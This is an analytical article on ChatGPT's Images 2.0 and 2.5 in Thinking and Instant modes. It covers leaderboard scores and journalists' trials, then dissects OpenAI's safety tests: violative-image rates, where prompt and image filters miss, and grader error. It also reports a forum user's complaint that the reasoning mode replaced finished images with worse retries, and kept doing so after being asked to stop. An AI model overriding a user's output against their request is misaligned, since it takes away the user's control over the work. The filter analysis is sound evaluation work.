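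Arena scores models with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two models' scores matters. Under the usual formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their pairings. gpt-image-2's lead of 242 points gives about 80%, so voters should still have preferred the Google picture about one time in five. Nano Banana 2's earlier lead over OpenAI's previous model was much smaller, at 32 points, which gives only 55%.

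The lead varied with the kind of picture. BestHub's *GPT-Image-2 Dominates Image Generation* lists a lead of 316 points in text rendering, equivalent to winning about 86% of pairings, and 197 points in artistic creation, or about 76%. BestHub has been wrong about prices, but its overall score and lead match Arena's. Text rendering depends mainly on the image model, so a better image model would plausibly gain most there.

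### Which version people voted on

Toback attributes the model's lead of more than 240 points on Arena to reasoning, saying that it pauses before drawing to map where objects should go and check its spelling. But the ranked entry probably did none of this, apart from any planning that the image model does by itself.

The Rundown AI gives the entry's name in September as "GPT-Image-2 (medium)". "Medium" is a quality setting that developers can choose for gpt-image-2, but since June it has also been a reasoning level in ChatGPT, so the label alone doesn't show whether the entry used Thinking mode. However, the other OpenAI entries on the board were Sunburst and Flare, which are also image models that developers use through the API, where OpenAI doesn't sell Thinking mode. Arena also labelled Nano Banana 2 as having web search in its launch post, and gave gpt-image-2 no such label.

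If so, a model without web search beat a model that had it in about four out of five pairings at launch. Most of what impressed voters in April was therefore available free in Instant mode. The result doesn't show that search is useless, because many prompts on a voting site don't need facts from the web.

People may once have voted on both modes. WhyOps' *ChatGPT Images 2.0* cites VentureBeat for the claim that "duct tape", a codename from the weeks before launch, was the Instant version and "packingtape" was the Thinking version. WhyOps is a weak source for this, and Arena's launch posts give a single score for gpt-image-2. If people did vote on both versions with the same kinds of prompts, the difference between the two scores would be the best available measure of whether people prefer pictures made with Thinking.

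Even that comparison would leave out much of what subscribers pay for. Voters choose between two single pictures, so they can't judge a set of eight, and they don't have to weigh a long wait against a slightly better picture, as users do.

### Rankings since April

OpenAI's newer models, Sunburst and Flare, had passed gpt-image-2 by September 9, the day after their release. The Rundown AI found Sunburst first that day, Flare second, gpt-image-2 third and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 fourth. MAI-Image-2.6 had been second on August 10, when Microsoft AI announced it in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

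CometAPI, which resells access to AI models, lists that month's scores as 1,421 for Sunburst, 1,399 for Flare and 1,381 for gpt-image-2. Sunburst's 40-point lead over gpt-image-2 corresponds to winning about 56% of pairings. The new models had only about 3,000 votes each, with a margin of error of 13 points either way, so Arena treated the order of Sunburst and Flare as unsettled. In text rendering, Flare led gpt-image-2 by 7 points with a margin of error of 22, so the lead is too small to show an improvement.

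The score for gpt-image-2 had meanwhile fallen from 1,512 to 1,381. The reason is unclear, but the pictures did not necessarily get worse. Scores also fell on a second site with blind votes, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June, its *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed gpt-image-2 at 1,339 and a rival, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, at 1,265. A later version listed them at 1,171 and 1,020. Two models from different companies are unlikely to have declined so much at the same time. The site probably shifted its scale or recalculated the scores after adding new models, and Arena may have done the same.

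Differences within one ranking at one time are safer to use:

| Ranking | Comparison | Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, April | gpt-image-2 over Nano Banana 2 with web search | 242 | 80% |
| Artificial Analysis, June | gpt-image-2 (high) over Nano Banana 2 | 84 | 62% |
| Arena, September | Sunburst over gpt-image-2 (medium) | 40 | 56% |
| Artificial Analysis, after the September release | Sunburst over gpt-image-2 (high) | 24 | 53% |
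| Artificial Analysis, after the September release | gpt-image-2 (high) over Grok Imagine 2.0 | 18 | 53% |

The first two rows give reason for caution about the 80% figure. They compare nearly the same two models, but gpt-image-2's expected share of wins was 18 points lower on Artificial Analysis, even though it ran at a higher quality setting there. The sites have different prompts and voters, and the size of the lead may depend on the mix of requests. gpt-image-2 came first on both sites, so its lead over Nano Banana 2 is clear, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

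In June, Artificial Analysis's top five also included Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, an entry marked "agentic" that scored 1,230. A voting site can therefore rank a system that does more than generate images, and label it as such. It could in principle include ChatGPT in Thinking mode, though someone would have to collect the images from ChatGPT itself.

The most recent results are from the week of November 23–29. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of Arena's rankings, reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the image board in 11th place with a score of 1,296, the highest position of any Chinese model. That score would have ranked first before gpt-image-2 came out, if the scale had stayed the same. IT之家 notes that models within each other's margin of error count as tied.

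### What journalists tried

Journalists' trials come closer to how people use ChatGPT, and some certainly involved Thinking mode. Ina Fried of Axios spent one day in April testing Images 2.0 on at least eight kinds of task. ChatGPT made a memorial card for a friend's cat with the cat's two favorite toys, put wedding photos into an old-style album, and designed a poster for a fictional look-alike contest and an infographic against candy corn. It also showed Fried's bedroom without clutter and turned sports photos into trading cards with team logos taken from the uniforms. Its mahjong cheat sheet was accurate but lacked polish.

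The clear failure was the mock newspaper, the task that most needed web search. The first attempt used old Axios articles, and Axios doesn't say how old they were. If they were from before December 2025, the model may not have searched at all, and a user would fix that by telling ChatGPT to search. If they were from the spring, the model searched but picked the wrong pages, and a user would fix that by giving it the date or a link.

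Fried doesn't say which mode made each picture, but the complaint about waiting for "all that added reasoning" shows that Thinking was on for at least some of them. Most of the other tasks needed no outside facts, so Instant might have done them just as well. Eight tasks are also too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask for, one clear failure would be compatible with a rate from under 1% to about 53%, at 95% confidence.

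Axios tried Images 2.5 in September, this time with visible reasoning. While ChatGPT worked on a portrait of Fried's cat Raven, its notes mentioned preserving the cat's "wonderfully unimpressed expression". This suggests that the reasoning model had picked out the expression from the photo as worth keeping. The note may not have affected the portrait, though, since Images 2.5 was better at likenesses anyway.

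A friend who wanted to extend an arm tattoo got four designs from ChatGPT, each shown next to the existing tattoo. The friend asked for lighter lines in some places, circled a spot that needed a change and finally asked for a design midway between two versions. ChatGPT also designed a logo for coverage of the 2028 Olympics, which had to include the Axios logo but avoid the rings and the word "Olympics". Its first attempt was "a bit underwhelming", but the design improved after Axios suggested a sun behind a downtown skyline. In both cases a person's judgment improved the result, and the model could not have worked out which tattoo the friend would like by checking its own output.

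ZDNET's trial is clearer about which mode was used. According to CW Pakistan (2026), which retold it, the reviewer used a Plus account with advanced reasoning turned on and tested whether ChatGPT could reproduce ZDNET's branding, which a pre-release version had struggled to do. Another summary, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Hands-On Test*, says the early version drew the ZDNET logo, among other things, inconsistently, and that the released version is significantly better at accurate text and brand styling. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images 2.0 Adds ‘Thinking’ to Generate Usable, Full-Page Graphics* reports large gains in practical design but also persistent errors that a person has to catch.

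A logo is a good test because any reader can compare the generated version with the real one. But the improvement between ZDNET's two rounds can't be credited to Thinking, because OpenAI may have changed the image model between the early version and the release, and it's unclear from the summaries whether the reviewer used reasoning in the first round. To isolate the effect of Thinking, the reviewer would have had to repeat the logo test in Instant.

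Some Reddit users also disliked the noise patterns in Images 2.5's pictures. A TechRadar writer reproduced the problem in tests and agreed with them in *‘The noise patterns are awful’*. The flaw seems to lie in how the image model renders surfaces, so better planning wouldn't remove it.

### Waiting times

Nobody in these trials timed the same prompt in both modes, so the reported waits are rough:

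- TechCrunch gave "just a few minutes" for something as complex as a comic with several panels.
- WhyOps puts Thinking at up to two minutes for a complex prompt and Instant at seconds.
- Bullock, a marketer who made ten infographics for a 4,000-word article in under ten minutes, reports about one minute per image.

Bullock recommends the free tier, which has only Instant, so a minute per image conflicts with WhyOps' "seconds". The infographics may have been more complex than the pictures WhyOps had in mind. Bullock may also have used a paid account, which is plausible because Bullock made ten images in one sitting and Particle.news says free users could make only a few a day. It seems safe to say that a detailed picture took around a minute or more in April in either mode, and that Thinking could add another minute or several. The image models have become faster since then.

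The difference hardly matters for a single poster, but it matters more when the first result is wrong. Four attempts at two minutes each take eight minutes, during which the user could have made several Instant versions and picked the best.

### Wrong facts and foreign text

A user's test of graphics about current events shows most clearly that a picture can win a vote and still get the facts wrong. In *chatgpt images2 vs nanoBanana2*, ChatGPT's baseball graphic credited Shohei Ohtani with a game-tying home run that Miguel Rojas had hit. The user counted seven core factual errors in ChatGPT's work and called it "an A+ design with an F in factual accuracy". Gemini's graphic about the Uber Cup, a badminton tournament for women's national teams, had the right players, scores and group rankings. Its one error was to give the venue as Chengdu, the Chinese city that had hosted the draw, instead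 of Horsens, Denmark, where the matches took place.

The graphics seem to have covered different sports, so the difference between seven errors and one may be partly or wholly due to unequal difficulty. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT was in Thinking mode. Errors about recent sports are expected in Instant mode, which has no search, but they would be much more serious in Thinking mode, because a home run by a named player is easy to look up.

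The baseball error may also have occurred because the model relied on partial knowledge instead of searching. Rojas hit a famous game-tying home run in the last game of the 2025 World Series, a few weeks before the model's knowledge cutoff. If the graphic was about that game, the model could have had some knowledge of it. Ohtani is the team's biggest star, so a model that fills a gap with the most likely name would choose his.

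Gemini's error would be harder to notice because Chengdu did have a connection with the tournament, and a search would turn up pages that mention both. A voter on Arena would have no reason to suspect the error, and would probably have preferred ChatGPT's better design to Gemini's more accurate one. One launch-week trial found the weather in an infographic correct, but a forecast is much easier to look up than the story of a match.

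There is even less evidence on text in other languages. The Next Web repeated a claim of about 99% accuracy in any language and script, but added that it still had to hold up in independent testing. WhyOps mentions a Chinese-language report that put the previous model at 90–95% and the new one near perfect. Neither article explains how these figures were measured. At 90–95% accuracy, a Chinese menu of 200 characters would have 10 to 20 wrong characters, compared with two at 99%.

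English-language reviewers are poorly placed to check text in other languages. A reporter who doesn't read Hindi can tell that a poster looks like Hindi, but can't spot a wrong vowel sign or an unnatural phrase. Reasoning could help with the phrase, because a language model writes it, but the vowel sign depends on the image model. Anyone printing a poster in a language they can't read should have a native speaker proofread it, whichever mode they use.

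### The weaknesses OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's list of weak points at launch included origami guides and Rubik's Cubes, which both need a precise model of the physical world. The company also named very dense or repetitive textures, such as grains of sand, according to eWeek.

A picture of a Rubik's Cube usually shows three faces with 27 colored squares, and it can have perfect light and reflections but still show a piece that can't exist. On a standard cube, for example, white is opposite yellow, so no corner piece can have both colors. Origami guides are harder to draw because each step has to follow from the previous one by a fold that paper allows, and one impossible step makes the rest of the guide useless.

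Thinking should help with some of these weaknesses. A reasoning model can list which colors may meet at a corner, or find a tested origami pattern on the web. But the image model still has to draw the result, and written plans didn't improve results on spatial tasks in the GenOlympiad experiments. In its list, OpenAI doesn't specify which weaknesses apply less in Thinking mode.

Axios' trials hardly tested these weak points. The closest was a joke anatomical diagram of Raven in September, which correctly labelled the eyes as a "gaze of judgment" and the brain as a "treat detection organ". A cat's eyes are easy to point at, so a diagram of a bicycle's gears, with a dozen small parts close together, would better test OpenAI's warning about arrows and labels. The successes in the press don't contradict the list, because reporters mostly asked for cards, posters and portraits, which the model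 does best.

### Finished images replaced by a retry

The most specific complaint about Thinking itself comes from the forum discussion under OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.5. A user wrote that with reasoning on, ChatGPT would show an image and then replace it with a retry or an edit, and that the first image was lost unless the user copied it quickly. Asking ChatGPT not to do this either didn't work or confused it. The user thought the reasoning model was trying to improve the picture, but found the edited version worse. The replacements didn't seem to happen in Instant.

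In a later, milder addition, the same user wrote that ChatGPT had begun to label the first image "preview", and concluded that the behavior was intentional. The user found the two versions nearly identical, with "nuance lost as much as there is enhancement gained", and wanted OpenAI to offer both.

Other posts in the discussion support part of this. One user says that ChatGPT with reasoning may inspect an image and generate it again if it deviates from the prompt, for example to remove unwanted text. Another describes reasoning that inspects a result and then takes another action. These posts make it fairly likely that Thinking sometimes redraws a finished picture, as OpenAI's mention of "self-check" suggests. They don't confirm that the second picture is usually worse, and removing unwanted text would make it better.

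An unfinished version shown during drawing could look much the same to a user. But the user describes the first picture as complete enough to be worth saving, and saw no replacement in Instant, which also draws with an image model. Both details count against that explanation. The "preview" label fits either explanation, and OpenAI hasn't said what the label means.

Little evidence outside the forum supports these reports. Axios did not mention a vanishing picture in either of its trials, although it had reasoning on in the September one. TechRadar complained of noise in the same version, but that is a different fault. Editing a finished picture might add noise or soften details, which would connect the two faults, but nobody has shown this.

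The loss is still plausible. When ChatGPT edits a picture, the image model makes a new one based on the old, which can change details the user didn't ask to change, as Engadget's reporter found with the cat. A checker that looks only for errors wouldn't detect that a face had lost some of its expression. In the WorldCast experiment, redrawing helped on average but not on every kind of task.

Another example from the discussion shows why it is hard to attribute a bad picture to reasoning. A user asked ChatGPT, at medium reasoning, for a creature that was part human and part snake, with an aura of "elegance and danger", and got a woman in a bikini and jewelry. The user then sent a slightly different prompt to Flare through the API. Because the prompt changed along with the switch from ChatGPT to the API, and the image model may have changed too, comparing the two pictures can't show whether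 the reasoning model or the image model was responsible for the bikini.

Forum complaints don't show how common a problem is, because satisfied users rarely post. OpenAI counted 4 billion images a week in November, and at that volume one spoiled image in a million would mean 4,000 a week, more than enough to fill a forum. But many users may not notice when an image is replaced, because the first one disappears.

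Someone could easily run a fairer test by saving both versions from 50 Thinking mode requests, hiding which came first, and asking other people to choose the better one and check it against the prompt. If the retries won about half the time, they would be adding waiting time without improving the images overall. A user who likes a preview can take a screenshot before it changes, though the screenshot may have a lower resolution than the finished file.

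## OpenAI's safety test of the two modes

The only direct comparison of Instant and Thinking with published figures is a safety test in OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0. OpenAI gave both modes prompts meant to produce images that break its content policy. Thinking produced such images less than a third as often as Instant, but the safety filters missed a larger share of them. These differences nearly cancel out, so in both modes a little under 1% of attempts would have shown the user a forbidden image.

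### How the test worked

OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to elicit images that violate its policies, across all the categories it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It ran them once in Instant, which produced 3,112 images. The first run in Thinking produced so few violating images that OpenAI repeated the prompts to measure the filters more accurately, for a total of 6,944 images in Thinking.

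An AI grader with high reasoning effort then checked each image against the policy ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI doesn't say whether a consensus required all ten judgements to agree or only most of them.

ChatGPT has two filters, either of which can stop an image. The prompt filter refuses forbidden requests. The image filter is the safety reasoning model that checks the image model's inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI has used both kinds of filter since it released the GPT-4o image generator in 2025.

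For the test, OpenAI seems to have let every prompt produce an image and then worked out what each filter would have done. This let it score both filters on the same images, but in normal use the prompt filter would have blocked many of the requests that produced violative images.

### The results

| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
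| Violative images the image filter caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violative images the prompt filter caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violative images at least one filter caught (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violative images both filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

A safe outcome is an image that didn't break the policy or that a filter would have stopped. The remaining images broke the policy and would have passed both filters. They made up 0.87% of images in Instant (27 of 3,112) and 0.84% in Thinking (58 of 6,944).

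The difference is about three images in 10,000, and rounding to 99.1% and 99.2% makes it look larger. Chance could shift it by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, so the test can't show which mode lets fewer forbidden images through. The two differences behind it, 22.0% against 6.7% and 96.1% against 87.5%, are much more certain, because chance would almost never produce gaps that large with this many images.

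If the filters had caught 96.1% of violative images in Thinking, as they did in Instant, they would have missed about 18 images instead of 58. Thinking would then have let through 0.26%, less than a third of Instant's rate.

OpenAI argues that Instant's higher rate of forbidden images does not weaken its overall safety, because the filters catch nearly all of them. The results support this as long as the filters work as they did in the test. But Instant relies on the filters more. If both filters failed completely, these prompts would produce a forbidden image 22.0% of the time in Instant and 6.7% of the time in Thinking.

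### Why Thinking makes fewer forbidden images

OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training in "safe completions", an approach it introduced with GPT-5. A model trained this way tries to turn a harmful request into a safe one. For example, if a user asked for a gory battle scene, it might plan one without the gore, and the image model would never receive the original request.

This is plausible, since a reasoning model has time to consider what a request would lead to. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Thinking also adds a different language model, longer reasoning and tools, and any of these could have changed the result. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to test the same reasoning model with and without the training.

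The gap may also be smaller in ChatGPT than in the test. OpenAI calls Instant "the base model" at one point and labels its results just "Images 2.0", so it may have sent the prompts straight to gpt-image-2, without the language model that very likely writes the image prompt in ChatGPT. That language model could refuse or soften some requests too, so Instant's users might get violative images from fewer than 22.0% of such prompts, even before filtering.

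OpenAI gives no figures on how useful the safe versions are. A user who wanted a historically accurate picture of a battlefield for a museum might find the softened version useless, but it would still count as a success in the test.

### Why the filters catch a smaller share

OpenAI doesn't explain why recall is lower in Thinking. The remaining harmful images may be harder to detect. The reasoning model probably also detects the harmful requests that are easy for the filters to catch, and makes them safe. That leaves the subtle cases, which the filters are more likely to miss.

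OpenAI's counts make it possible to check this, because they show how many images both filters caught, how many only one caught and how many neither caught. The rates below are calculated from those counts:

| Violative images per 1,000 generated | Instant | Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by both filters | 150.7 | 24.9 | −83% |
| Caught by only one filter | 60.7 | 33.6 | −45% |
| Missed by both filters | 8.7 | 8.4 | −4% |

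Thinking mode removed most of the images that both filters catch and almost none of the images that both miss. This would be expected if the reasoning model recognizes roughly the same cases as the filters. If so, the filters are no worse in Thinking mode, but they catch a smaller share of images because fewer of the remaining ones are easy to catch.

It also means that the reasoning model and the filters protect against fairly similar things. Thinking reduced violative images by about 70% overall, but it reduced those that got past both filters by only 4%. If the mistakes of the reasoning model and the filters had been independent, the two reductions would have been about the same.

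Harder cases may not fully explain the drop, because the prompt filter's recall fell by 29 points and the image filter's by 10. One possible reason for the difference is that Thinking sometimes adds a forbidden detail that the user didn't clearly request, which leaves the prompt filter little to detect. OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt filter in the test read the user's own words or the prompt that the reasoning model wrote.

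Mistakes by the grader could produce the same pattern. If the grader wrongly judged 0.8% of the harmless images to be violative, and both filters correctly let them pass, the results would count each one as a miss by the filters. Instant produced about 2,400 harmless images, so about 19 of its 27 misses would be false. Thinking produced about 6,500, so about 52 of its 58 would be. Without those images, recall would be about 99% in both modes, and the filters would no longer appear weaker in Thinking.

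The 0.8% is an assumption, and OpenAI has not published an error rate for the grader. Judging each image ten times should reduce random errors, but it would not help if the grader misunderstood part of the policy, because it would make the same mistake each time.

The grader could also mistake an unsafe image for a safe one. If it and the filters all overlook the same forbidden detail, the image counts as safe in the results. This could easily happen if the grader and the filters come from similar models trained on the same policies. The true rate of unsafe images could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8–0.9%.

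People could settle much of this by checking how many of the 85 images that both filters missed (27 from Instant and 58 from Thinking) really broke the policy, and whether those from Thinking were more subtle. OpenAI may have done such a review internally, but it has not published one.

### What the figures leave out

OpenAI stresses that it designed the prompts to cause violations, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users see a forbidden image. That depends on how common such prompts are, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Even a small share could matter, since OpenAI counted 4 billion images a week in November. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts and the failure rate were still 0.85%, about 3,400 forbidden images a week would get through. The one-in-10,000 share is hypothetical, and the failure rate may have changed because OpenAI has changed both the image models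 and the filters since April.

The repeated runs add some uncertainty to the results for Thinking. Two full runs of 3,112 prompts would give 6,224 images and three would give 9,336, but OpenAI reports 6,944. OpenAI may have stopped partway through a third run, repeated only some of the prompts or left out attempts that produced no image. If it repeated some prompts more often than others, those prompts have more weight in the 6.7% figure.

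Repeated images are also less informative than images from new prompts, because a prompt that causes trouble once may do so again. If no prompt ran more than three times, the 58 missed images could have come from as few as 20 prompts. Recall in Thinking is therefore more uncertain than it would be if each image came from a different prompt.

The test also doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless pictures. A filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall but would be useless. A full assessment would also need the filters' precision, the share of blocked images that broke the policy. The results for Images 2.0 don't distinguish between categories or degrees of harm either, so a film poster with slightly too much blood and a convincing sexual image of a real person would each count as one violation.

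OpenAI reports no separate results for Thinking's searched content or image sets. It doesn't say how many of the prompts led to a web search, or whether any asked for several images. Search could make a harmful image more accurate by supplying details of a recent event, but it could also help the reasoning model recognize that a request concerns a real person. For a set of eight images, the filters must check all eight, and a single miss would let the user see a forbidden image.

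### Realistic fakes

OpenAI considered realism the main new danger of Images 2.0. It warned that, without safeguards, the model could make more convincing deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people, places or events), including political and sexual ones. This risk comes mainly from gpt-image-2, so it applies to both modes.

OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for deepfakes. They can be harder for a filter to recognize than violence or nudity because the picture may look harmless. A photograph of a politician shaking hands with someone, for example, is a problem only if the meeting never happened or the picture is meant to deceive. A filter can't determine either from the image alone, so the wording of the request matters more.

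### Biology safeguards

OpenAI also checks new models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, under its Preparedness Framework. For Images 2.0, it tried to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and had a bioweapons expert examine them. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the result accurate enough that it might help.

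OpenAI therefore applied, as a precaution, the safeguards it uses for models with "high" capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the safety reasoning model applies it to everything that goes into or comes out of the image model. OpenAI tested this filter on 772 images and found that the filter's recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's text filters, but it published neither figure. AI models and people also review conversations afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some accounts.

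It is unclear whether the expert saw images from Instant, Thinking or both. The mode could matter because accurate text makes such an infographic dangerous, and Thinking is designed to research and plan text. However, the reasoning model has its own biology safeguards, which might stop a request earlier.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a different test for Images 2.5. OpenAI gave the image model biology and cybersecurity questions that it normally gives to language models, and told it to write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture. Only the answer was graded. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "high" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards.

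These results don't show that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0, because one is an expert's opinion of an infographic and the other is a score on a set of questions. The newer test also provides little evidence about Thinking mode, in which a language model does the reasoning. Experiments on other tasks have found that image models reason much worse inside a picture than language models do in text, so a weak answer from Sunburst alone doesn't show what it would draw if a strong reasoning model wrote its prompts.

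### Provenance marks

OpenAI attaches metadata to generated images in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, and embeds an invisible watermark in the picture itself. For Images 2.0, OpenAI said it would use the watermark with internal tools to help assess whether its products had made a given image.

With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, for images made in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The watermark complements the metadata stored alongside the picture. Metadata can hold more information, but websites sometimes discard it when they process an upload, and the watermark doesn't depend on it.

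Neither mark shows whether a picture's content is true. A race poster with the wrong start time would carry the same marks as a correct one. A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is a real photograph, since another company's model may have made it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the marks record which mode made an image.

### The cards for Images 2.5 and 2.6

In September, OpenAI published new results for Images 2.0 as a baseline for the two new image models:

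| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Violative image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is almost twice the April rate, but this doesn't show that it became less safe. OpenAI doesn't say whether it reused the April prompts. The September prompts may have been harder, and the filters or the grader may have been different. For the same reasons, Sunburst's 1.09% can't be compared with the 0.84% for Thinking in April. Images 2.5 can be compared only with the September baseline.

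Even in that comparison, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of forbidden images shown, either overall or in any category. It used a McNemar test, which looks only at the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. Both new models did produce more safe images and need fewer blocks, and these changes were statistically significant. Image models can therefore become safer before the filters are applied, even without Thinking mode's reasoning.

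OpenAI did not correct for the number of comparisons. Its results cover three outcomes for two new models, overall and in nine categories, for a total of 60 comparisons. Twelve were statistically significant, compared with about three expected by chance if nothing had changed.

In the September results, the role of the filters varied widely by category. With Sunburst, 90.4% of political prompts led to a safe image, but only 10.4% of sexual prompts did. The filters blocked nearly all of the other sexual prompts, and 0.52% ended in a violative image. A similar breakdown for Thinking would be useful because, despite the low overall rate in April, there could be a category in which the reasoning model rarely makes the request safe.

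Some categories are too small for a reliable comparison. In extremism, the share of violative images shown fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models. These percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the drop is probably a single image. The highest rates were for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI says such increases are not statistically significant.

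OpenAI also acknowledges that the automatic labels may contain errors, and that the findings hold only for a fixed set of adversarial prompts and for the models and safeguards it tested. These limits apply equally to the April test.

OpenAI reports the September results by image model rather than by mode, and doesn't say which mode produced the Images 2.0 baseline. It was probably not Thinking, because blocked and violative images together made up 24.7% of the baseline, close to Instant's 22.0% violative rate in April and far above Thinking's 6.7%. This comparison is rough, since the prompts may have differed and some of the blocked requests might have led to harmless images.

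OpenAI had also changed the filters by September. The prompt filter now uses a language model to check requests, and another filter analyzes uploaded pictures together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. These changes could have helped Thinking in particular, since the prompt filter caught less than half of its policy-violating images in April. Without separate results, it's impossible to say whether they did.

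OpenAI published a system card for Images 2.6 after the November release. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety documents, describes the card as covering the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The description doesn't mention Thinking or give any figures, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI tested the mode separately again.
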